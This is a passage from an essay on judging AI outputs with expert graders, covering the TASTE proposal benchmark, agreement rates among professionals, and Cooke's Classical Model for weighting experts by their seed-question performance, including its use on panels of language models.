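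Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues improvised that part of the estimate by taking one person's score for each proposal. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. After they removed four proposals that appeared especially often, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst scored 41%. Even the best score is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would reach 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not guessing.

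*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. These models do far better than earlier ones on other tests, but they were no better at predicting these researchers' choices. They may lack research judgment, or the labels may capture something other than research quality.

### Whether the TASTE labels measure good judgment

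The researchers had 90 minutes to read the 15 proposals for five questions and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons for 129 disagreements from the discussions. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both had found the text confusing, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably have settled many of these disagreements.

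In 23% of the disagreements, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. More time might not have helped with these, because only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which is closer to the psychiatrists' dispute about standards.

The final labels also come mainly from clear-cut cases. Researchers are more likely to agree with a colleague who scores two proposals 2 and 4 than with one who scores them 3 and 4, so the 77% overstates how often they would agree about a typical pair. Funders and supervisors often have to choose between several good proposals, but only 8 of the 50 proposals in the benchmark scored 4 or 5 from the researchers whose labels it uses.

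Baig and colleagues selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, and did not remove pairs because others disagreed. This is reasonable if the aim is to find labels that others would support. But they tested these filters on the same data they used to estimate agreement, so a new set of researchers might agree less. The labels also reflect very few people's views, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and a second supplied 27.

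The 77% figure also measures only how often the researchers agreed, and their accuracy could be higher or lower. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers independently pick it equally often. They would agree 77% of the time if each was right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always picked the better proposal would then score about 87%, because about 13% of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers shared misconceptions, they could agree 77% of the time while being right much less often.

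The comparison with the models is uneven too. The labels come from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model worked alone. The instructions also told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Some of the gap therefore reflects a failure to follow a grading instruction rather than poor judgment about research.

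Most importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so a label records only which one a researcher preferred. There is good reason to doubt that such preferences predict results, because the experts whom Wen and colleagues asked to choose between competing AI methods did no better than guessing. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring experimental results. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the findings to plan the next ones. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

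These results are compatible with TASTE because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Sherburn gave the models a problem and a way to score progress on it. The TASTE researchers judged which problems were worth working on, and it may take years to score those judgments, if they can be scored at all. Preferences may be the only labels available for such questions, but a model that learns to predict them learns what a few researchers like, not necessarily which problems are worth working on.

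### Agreement among other professionals

Several other studies have measured how often professionals agree about AI outputs. Their figures are not directly comparable, because they use different measures and tasks:

| Study | Year | Graders and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 2025 | Specialists ranked work from their own occupations | 71% |
| De Silva and colleagues | 2026 | Maintenance experts rated a model's reasoning | 85%, kappa 0.22 to 0.28 |
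| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* | 2026 | Clinicians compared explanations for faithfulness | −0.06, corrected for chance |
| Jafari and colleagues | 2026 | Psychiatrists scored mental health replies | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Baig and colleagues | 2026 | Safety researchers compared proposals, before discussion | 53% |

If chance agreement in *GDPval* was 50%, as it would be for simple choices between two equally popular options, 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42. The maintenance experts had a lower kappa, even though their raw agreement was 85%. The *GDPval* specialists spent far longer on each comparison than the TASTE researchers did, which may have helped them agree, but finished reports may also be easier to judge than research plans.

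Clinicians disagree about real patients as well as AI outputs. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. A psychiatrist who grades a chatbot doesn't assess a patient and sees only one message and one reply. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so even a unanimous panel could misjudge which replies put suicidal users at risk.

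## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When two psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply is dangerous, an evaluator can get evidence about which is the better judge by asking both of them seed questions, whose answers the evaluator knows or will soon know. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, named for its likeness to classical hypothesis testing, turns experts' results on these questions into weights for their other answers.

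### From questions to percentiles

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its next 100 patients will faint again in the year after a valve replacement. Nobody has the data to answer this target question, so the analyst adds seed questions, such as how many of last year's patients were back in hospital within 30 days, which a registry will publish next month. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) lists 13 steps. Seven come before the experts answer anything, including a pilot test of the questions and training for the experts.

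For each question, an expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, such as 4, 12 and 30 patients. The analyst assumes nothing more about her beliefs and spreads the probability evenly within each of the four ranges defined by these percentiles.

The percentile format suits quantities that can take many values. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives a case where it fails. An expert thinks one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. Her 5th percentile must be below one, so she says zero, which implies a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased.

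### Statistical accuracy

If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall in the four ranges in these shares:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N seed questions, the analyst works out the observed shares, s, and measures how far they are from p with a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. A range that contained no true values adds nothing to the sum. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I(s, p), which is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large.

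Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. For A, one true value is below her 5th percentile, four are between her 5th percentile and her median, five are between her median and her 95th percentile, and none is above her 95th percentile. B's counts for the same four ranges are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values are outside her 90% intervals.

| Expert | Counts | I(s, p) | 2N·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
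|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

No expert can score 1 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require 5% of the answers, or half an answer, to fall in each tail. The highest possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. An expert whose 90% intervals contained all ten answers could score at most 0.55, since such intervals should miss about one answer in ten.

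Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical intervals, but one also got four medians exactly right. Her score was 0.39 and the other expert's was 0.83, because the method counts a true value that equals the median as falling in the range below it. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to treat any score above about 0.05 as good and not to compare such scores closely. But the weights depend on the exact scores, so this rule would cut the more accurate expert's weight by about half. The score also doesn't reflect how far the true value fell outside an interval. A true value just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher.

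### The information score

An expert could be well calibrated and still give intervals too wide to be useful. The second score therefore measures how concentrated her probabilities are compared with a background measure, a distribution the analyst chooses to represent knowing almost nothing. By default, it is uniform over a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, plus a margin of 10% at each end. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts make it uniform on a logarithmic scale instead.

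If rᵢ is the background probability of the expert's i-th range, her information score on one question is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

and the analyst averages this over the questions. On a question about a percentage, with a background from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the width, to 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although that interval is three times as wide, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

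The true answer has almost no effect on an expert's information score. Other experts' answers do affect it because they help set the background range, so information scores from different panels are not strictly comparable.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, provided that her statistical accuracy reaches a cutoff, α:

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise w = 0

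Suppose A's average information score is 0.5 and B's is 1.5. With a cutoff low enough to keep both:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 99.2% |
| B | 0.0018 | 1.5 | 0.0027 | 0.8% |

The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions for each target question, using these weights:

combined distribution = Σ wₑfₑ / Σ wₑ

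Here fₑ is expert e's distribution. If A put the chance of more than 20 patients fainting at 10% and B put it at 60%, the combined chance would be about 10.4%.

B cannot make up for her poor accuracy by giving narrower intervals. To match A's product, she would need an information score of about 189. Halving the distances between her percentiles adds at most 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62, so she would have to halve them about 300 times. Each halving would also tend to leave more true values outside her intervals. Cooke chose the information measure partly because it changes slowly. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). The information score therefore matters mainly when comparing experts who are about equally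 accurate.

A panel on the threat that Asian carp pose to Lake Erie shows the same pattern. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of 11 fisheries specialists on 15 seed questions, such as what share of a yellow perch's diet is fish. The specialist with the highest information score, 1.47, had a statistical accuracy of 0.006, so the product of the two scores was 0.008. Another specialist had an information score of 0.86 and a statistical accuracy of 0.76, for a product of 0.65.

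The second specialist got all the weight because of how the analysts set the cutoff. Analysts can try each expert's accuracy as a cutoff, score the resulting combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives it the highest product. Cooke notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In the carp study, it excluded two specialists because their accuracy was lower, even though their products, 0.67 and 0.68, were slightly higher than the second specialist's. Analysts can instead fix the cutoff at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to include everyone.

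Hanea and Nane reply to critics of this procedure that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because the excluded experts still help set the range of possible answers and their knowledge often overlaps with that of the remaining experts. Even so, the carp panel's combined forecast was essentially one person's.

These weights are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights replace her average information score with her score on the question at hand, so she gets more weight on questions where she gives narrower intervals. Colson and Cooke say item weights are used most often. Item weights work only if experts can tell which questions they know more about. When Hanea and Nane re-ran 74 studies, item weights made the combined distribution more informative than global weights did in 57% of cases, but more statistically accurate in only 21%.

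### Why the cutoff makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is strictly proper if people get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one example. Cooke proved that the product of the two scores has this property in the long run if there is a cutoff above zero and the expert regards the questions as independent.

Suppose A wants to look more informative, so she gives intervals that she thinks have only an 80% chance of containing the truth. With enough seed questions, about 20% of the true values will fall outside them, her accuracy score will drop below the cutoff, and she will get no weight. Without a cutoff, she would still get some weight, and because information has no upper limit, extremely narrow intervals could in theory make up for her low accuracy. Intervals that are too wide would also lower her accuracy score, because too few true values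 would fall outside them, and they would reduce her information score.

The theory requires a cutoff but does not determine its value, and it offers little guidance on short tests. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports simulations with five seed questions in which calibrated experts averaged an accuracy score of 0.50, while experts whose 90% intervals contained only 80% of true values averaged 0.41. If A's beliefs follow a bell curve, narrowing her intervals that much would add about 0.2 to her information score. If that score started at 0.5, the expected product of her accuracy and information scores would rise from 0.25 to about 0.29, so she could gain by exaggerating her confidence on a test that short.

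Cooke rejects choosing weights only to give the combined distribution the best score, without considering whether they encourage honest answers, because on real data such weights generally do not reflect how well each expert did. An expert with a good record could then have little influence, and might try to tilt her answers to get the result she wanted.

### Why Cooke does not add up scores question by question

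The Brier score and similar rules score each forecast separately and then average the results. Cooke objects that this rewards honesty without necessarily rewarding quality. Suppose an expert gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on each of 100 tosses. Each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails, so her average is the same after 100 heads as after 50, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that she was wrong about the coin. A score based on the whole set of tosses can detect this error.

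Nane and Cooke give a second example, in which two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1 of the 100 days in each group below 50% and on 99 of the 100 in each group above. The badly calibrated forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.17, because she separates wet days from dry ones well enough to outweigh her poor calibration. Nane and Cooke's own figures are twice these because they use the doubled version of the score.

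Cooke warns against basing decisions on such a forecaster, but whether that warning holds depends on the decision. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right on 990 days by following her, and on only 750 by following the calibrated forecaster. An insurer who used her forecasts to set prices would charge 45 times too much on the days when she said 45%. Cooke's objection is therefore strongest when the probability itself needs to be right, as in most risk studies.

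### Choosing seed questions

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so the two sets should be as alike as possible. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions from the same field. In their example, a panel forecasts the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, and the seed questions are about recent figures that the World Health Organization will publish the following month. The next best choices are past facts from the same field that the experts have not seen, often from unpublished reports, and predictions from a neighbouring field. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

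Sometimes the questions with known answers can only come from a neighbouring field. When a parasite infected a species of oyster for the first time, there were no data on that pairing, so analysts asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected species.

A good seed question also makes experts reason under uncertainty, not just recall facts. It should have the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between them. Analysts usually need a specialist's help to write seed questions, and that specialist cannot then join the panel.

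The usual advice is to ask eight to ten seed questions. Experts answered between 7 and 21 seed questions in the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed, and exactly ten in 21 of those studies. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they say this comes from experience rather than research on fatigue.

With ten questions, only large differences in calibration can be detected. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% intervals contain 60% of true values. This simulated expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five seed questions and 14% of the time on ten. Removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites critics who calculate that detecting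 a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Cooke's defence is that experts on real panels usually differ very widely in accuracy. Colson and Cooke report that in 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to tell the best expert from the worst, but not to rank the experts in between reliably. Researchers have separately and directly tested whether the resulting weights improve the answers to target questions.

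### Adapting the method to categorical labels

Most reference labels in AI evaluation are categories, such as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, or the better of two answers. Experts can give a probability for each option, but they cannot give percentiles as they would for a numerical quantity. Cooke's original method includes a version for questions with categorical answers, although hardly anyone has used it.

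Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, explain how it works for events that either happen or do not. The analyst sorts an expert's forecasts into groups by stated probability. If a group has n forecasts with probability p, and a share s of the events happened, its mismatch is

2n × [s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]

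The analyst adds up the groups' values and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. The distribution should have one degree of freedom for each group that contains forecasts, because an empty group adds nothing to the total. For questions with K options, the bracket becomes a sum over all the options, and each group that contains forecasts adds K − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a cardiologist and a colleague both judge 100 of a model's diagnoses as right or wrong, and scans later show which judgments were correct. Each expert is 90% sure of 50 judgments and 60% sure of the other 50.

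| Grader | Correct when 90% sure | Correct when 60% sure | Total mismatch | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 35 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 15.5 | 0.0004 |
| Colleague | 44 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

The natural background for the information score gives every option an equal chance, so that

information = Σ pⱼ ln(K·pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability the expert gives to option j. With two options, a judgment made with 90% confidence scores 0.37, one made with 60% confidence scores 0.02, and the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69. The two graders stated the same probabilities, so their information scores are equal and the colleague would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

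This version needs many more seed questions than the version with percentiles. If the cardiologist had made only ten judgments at 90% and got seven right, her accuracy score would have been 0.08, which is not low enough to show that she was overconfident. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that each group should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events. That means 40 judgments at 90% confidence and 80 at 95%, or nearly 300 to fill ten groups from 5% to 95%. An evaluator could reduce the minimum to 66 by asking graders to choose from only three levels of confidence, such as 60%, 75% and 90%.

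With smaller samples, the evaluator can replace the chi-square approximation with a simulation that draws outcomes from the expert's stated probabilities thousands of times and counts how often the mismatch is at least as large as the expert's own. Hanea and Nane also tried an exact test, but it compares only the number of events that happened with the total the expert's probabilities imply. An expert who said 90% for 50 events and 10% for another 50 would get a perfect score if half of each group happened, because her errors would cancel out.

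Seed items for AI evaluation can come from any question that later gets a firm answer. A mathematician could judge whether a model's argument is valid before a program checks a formal version of it. A cardiologist could predict whether deleting the clinic's address from a letter will change a model's diagnosis, or whether a patient will faint again within a year. The evaluator should mix these items in with ordinary grading so that experts give them the same care.

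The seed items should also be independent. If 50 of them depend on the same medical guideline, an expert who has misread it could get all 50 wrong, and the formula would count that one mistake as 50 separate errors. Each kind of judgment also needs its own seed items, since a cardiologist's good record on diagnoses would not justify giving more weight to her judgments about mechanisms.

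## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights require seed questions, which an analyst can skip when giving every expert the same weight. Good seed questions are slow to write, so the effort is worthwhile only if performance weights produce better answers to the target questions. The correct answers to the target questions may stay unknown for years, so researchers have tested the weights mostly on the seed questions.

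### Separating the questions that set the weights from those that test them

The simplest test treats the combined distribution as one more expert and computes its combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information score). Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. But the analysts had used the answers to the same questions to set the performance weights. Suppose 20 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. There is about a two-in-three chance that somebody gets at least eight right. A method that gives that person all the weight will look skilful on those ten tosses but do no better than anyone else on the next ten.

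*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an older set of 45 studies, in which performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. It adds that the comparison may also have favoured performance weights because it used the same formula to set the weights and to evaluate them.

Cross-validation keeps the same formula, but the analyst sets the weights on some of the seeds (the training set), scores the combination on the rest (the test set), and repeats this for other ways of splitting them. A study with ten seeds has 45 possible training sets of eight, each leaving two seeds for the test. The analyst averages the combined scores over all 45 tests, once for performance weights and once for equal weights, and divides the first average by the second. A ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

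Splitting the seed questions into training and test sets involves a compromise. Good and bad experts are hard to tell apart on only a few training questions, so the weights vary widely between training sets. But a larger training set leaves fewer test questions, which makes the measure of performance coarser. With two test questions, statistical accuracy can take only five values, from 0.0075 to 0.94. Colson and Cooke put 80% of the seed questions in the training set, mainly because the weights are fairly stable by then and resemble those the full study would use.

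At that split, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. They won in only 19 when 20% of the seeds were used for training. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weights won in 42. The typical ratio was 1.63 overall, but it was 2.1 in studies whose best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5 and 1.2 in the others. Performance weights therefore add little when a panel has no good expert.

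The advantage of performance weights comes from their more informative distributions. Their statistical accuracy on the test questions was lower, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted distributions had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted ones, which corresponds roughly to 90% intervals half as wide.

Cooke and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest. But on tests of two to five questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would average between 0.50 and 0.56, so equal weights are close to calibrated. Performance weights average 0.43, about what an expert would get if her 90% intervals contained only 75% to 80% of the true values. Whether narrower intervals are worth this loss of accuracy depends on how they will be used. A safety regulator who needs to know how bad things could get might reasonably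 prefer equal weights.

Even if performance weights beat equal weights overall, the weights in a particular study can be unreliable. In a 2018 study of how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, which gives 560 possible training sets of 13. Eight experts received weight from at least one training set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0, where the forecast ignored the expert, to 1, where it used only that expert, depending on which three questions the analyst held back.

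### Predictions of a single number

Distance from the true value is a useful second test because the Classical Model's scores don't reward closeness. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark and compared it with the median of a combined distribution, which they built from the experts' full distributions using either equal or performance weights.

The question about *Salmonella* in ground beef, where the true count was 200, shows why the two approaches differ. The 48 experts' medians averaged 533, presumably because some very high guesses pulled the average up. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

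Over 570 predictions, the benchmark's error was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues report these as gains of 65% and 46%, but the share of the error removed is about 39% and 32%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking experts for distributions and combining them properly, which can be done with equal weights. Performance weights reduced error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

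Colson and Cooke cite a fairer comparison by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who held questions back for testing. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from splitting 62 studies in every possible way, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

### The argument over leave-one-out tests

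Robert Clemen first asked in 2008 how performance weights would do on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then to 40 studies and found none. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen also found that performance weights gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, which agrees with the later results.

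Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's scores for the original studies differ widely from the published ones, and that nobody had checked Lin and Cheng's code against the standard software. They also consider the test itself biased against performance weights.

Cooke demonstrates the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The analyst weights each expert by the probability their forecast assigned to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, these probabilities are equal, so each expert gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%.

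Now the analyst removes one of the tails and resets the weights on the other nine tosses. These contain more heads than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined chance of heads becomes

(4/5) × 0.8 + (1/5) × 0.2 = 0.68

But the missing toss is a tail, to which the combination now gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head tilts the weights the other way and does the same damage. Over all ten tosses, the probability that the combined forecasts give to the results falls, relative to a steady 50% forecast, by a factor of

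(0.32/0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

If the analyst had used the weights from the original ten tosses to predict ten new tosses, performance weights and equal weights would have done equally well. Performance weights did worse only because the test removes a question before setting the weights, which favours the experts who got that question wrong.

Weights in real studies can also change a lot when one seed question is removed. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, the leading expert had 77% of the weight. When Cooke removed the 23 seed questions one at a time, that share ranged from 41% to 100%.

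The coin example is extreme because the experts are tied, which makes equal weights the best possible answer. If one expert were much better than the others, removing a question might change very little. Colson and Cooke's own tests, which hold back a fifth of the questions, probably have the same bias in a milder form. Cooke warned about this in 2013 and advised using less than half of the seeds for training. The bias cannot explain the 42 wins, because it works against performance weights, but it may explain part of their lower accuracy.

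### Whether seed scores measure expertise

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments can determine whether unequal weights are useful. Their underlying objection is that reliable and valid measures of subject expertise are very hard to construct, which leaves analysts no sound basis for unequal weights. Equal weights avoid this problem. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance.

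A seed score mixes knowledge of the subject with skill at stating percentiles, and you can't tell from a good score how much of each an expert has. Knowledge does contribute to the score. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. But the gap between teachers and students is probably much wider than the gaps within a panel of specialists.

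What the score measures may not matter for prediction, as long as the score identifies the experts who will do better next time. But it does affect which questions the score can be used for. Skill with percentiles should help an expert on almost any numerical question, while detailed knowledge of heart valves will not help her judge a psychiatric reply.

Forecasts of events that soon happen test weighting schemes more directly than seed questions do. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared weighting schemes on predictions of US Covid-19 cases and deaths. Weights based on past performance improved the combined forecasts of computer models for deaths, but not the combined forecasts of people. When the researchers used a different method to fill in the forecasts people had skipped, performance weighting was associated with an improvement for people too. Because the human result depended on how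 missing forecasts were filled in, it is weak evidence for either performance weights or equal weights.

### Testing whether experts differ by more than luck

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) complain that supporters of equal weights seem to carry no burden of proof beyond raising doubts. They argue that anyone who ignores performance is making a testable assumption, which they call the random expert hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, differences in experts' scores reflect luck, tiredness or the choice of questions rather than lasting differences between the experts.

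The shuffling test checks the hypothesis that no expert is consistently better or worse than the others. It shuffles the answers to each seed question among the experts, so a scrambled expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. If the hypothesis is true, the scrambled experts should differ from one another in performance about as much as the real ones do. If some people are consistently good or bad, shuffling will spread their answers around and make the scrambled experts perform more alike.

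Suppose one expert's intervals miss the truth on one of ten questions, and another's miss on six of the others. Under shuffling, each of the seven misses is equally likely to go to either expert, and a split at least as uneven as six to one occurs in one shuffle out of eight. A single pair therefore gives only weak evidence, so the test depends on pooling many panels.

Cooke and colleagues compared the real and shuffled panels on eight measures, including the average, highest and lowest statistical accuracy. By chance alone, a real panel's average accuracy would beat the median of its shuffled versions about half the time. It did so in 42 of the 49 panels. A more sensitive test scores each real panel's position among its shuffled versions from 0 to 1, then adds up the scores. Chance alone would give a total of about 24.5, with a standard deviation of 2.02. The actual total was 38.4, and the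 probability of a total at least that high by chance alone is about 3 in a trillion.

The lowest scores were harder to attribute to luck than the highest ones. This suggests that the evidence for dropping the worst experts is stronger than the evidence for giving all the weight to the best.

Some panels may have no real differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues subtract 38.4 from 49 and interpret the remaining 10.6, about a fifth of the panels, as the number where the hypothesis may be true. This estimate is unreliable because the 10.6 is a sum of p-values, and a panel in which only luck was at work would add 0.5 to it on average, not 1. The whole sum could therefore come from about 21 such panels, or there could be no such panels if every panel had real differences that were often too small for its seed questions to reveal.

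Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting the idea that equal weights are at least as good. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to set good weights, and averaging can cancel errors that a single expert would pass on. Cross-validation is better evidence of how the two weightings compare. In one of Colson and Cooke's studies, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights beat equal weights on the full set of seeds but scored less than half as well on held-out questions.

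### From seed questions to the questions of interest

Cross-validation and shuffling use only seed questions, so they can show whether an expert who does well on some seeds tends to do well on others, but not whether she will do well on the target questions. An evaluator who weights AI graders by their seed scores has to assume that this skill carries over to the target questions.

The assumption that accuracy on seed questions carries over to target questions is riskier in AI grading than in a typical risk study. A volcanologist's seeds and targets may concern the same volcano. A grader's seeds are items with checkable answers, such as a diagnosis that a scan will settle, but the evaluator most needs her judgment on items that can't be checked. A cardiologist, for example, has had more feedback on diagnoses than on mechanisms, so her accuracy on diagnoses may not show how well she judges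 claims about mechanisms.

Performance weights based on diagnoses will help with judgments about mechanisms if the best diagnosticians are also the best at mechanisms, even if every cardiologist is worse at mechanisms than at diagnoses. The weights do harm if the order changes. If four graders are equally good on the target questions and make independent errors, the average of their scores has half the typical error of any one grader. Giving one grader all the weight because of an irrelevant seed score therefore doubles the typical error compared with equal weights.

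Seeds that resemble one another can hide this problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three social-science studies whose seeds often asked about the same quantity in several regions or years. By its baseline estimates, 18 to 21 such questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds had an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them would carry more information than about 15 independent ones. Cross-validation on related seeds may also make the weights look more dependable than they are, because the same unexpected outcomes can affect both the training and test questions. A hospital that took all its seeds from cases of valve disease could get stable weights that were useless for judging advice about epilepsy.

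### Weighting panels of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied what they call Cooke weighting to language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and the harder MMLU-Pro, giving a probability for every option. Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

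Their formula is not the Classical Model's. It averages the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct answer, then sets the model's weight in that subject in proportion to

exp(average of ln p)

This is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that always assigned 80% to the right answer would get twice the weight of one that always assigned it 40%. The formula has no cutoff, and it adds up scores question by question, which Cooke advises against. The experiment therefore tests the general idea of weighting by seed performance more than it tests his method.

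The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro targets that each approach answered correctly:

| Panel | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal weights | Seed-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar frontier models | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Weighting mattered more in the mixed panel, where it gained four points over equal weights. The weighted panel still did no better than the best single model, but it made fewer confident mistakes. It was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model alone.

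Zheng and Zhang also added to a panel of three real models five artificial members that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The panel answered 67.4% of the economics questions correctly with equal weights and 88.9% with seed-based weights. The seed-based weights could adapt because the seeds included economics questions.

This is somewhat encouraging for a project that hires human graders, since seed scores can limit the influence of a grader who is confidently wrong in one field. But Zheng and Zhang drew seeds and targets at random from the same subjects, which made it easy for skill on the seeds to carry over to the targets. They also had an answer key for every target. We can't tell from their results whether a cardiologist's record on diagnoses predicts her judgment of mechanisms. Her answers would also cost more than a model's. In the mixed panel, accuracy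 rose from 85.9% with five seeds per subject to 87.4% with fifty, but few specialists would agree to answer fifty seeds in every subject.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) infers each model's reliability without seeds, from the pattern of answers across a panel. The resulting weights raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points to 76.9%, about as high as weights fitted using known answers. However, the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the panel's stated confidence averaged about 99%. Such a method would also reward human graders for mistakes they share.

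## Combining several experts' judgments

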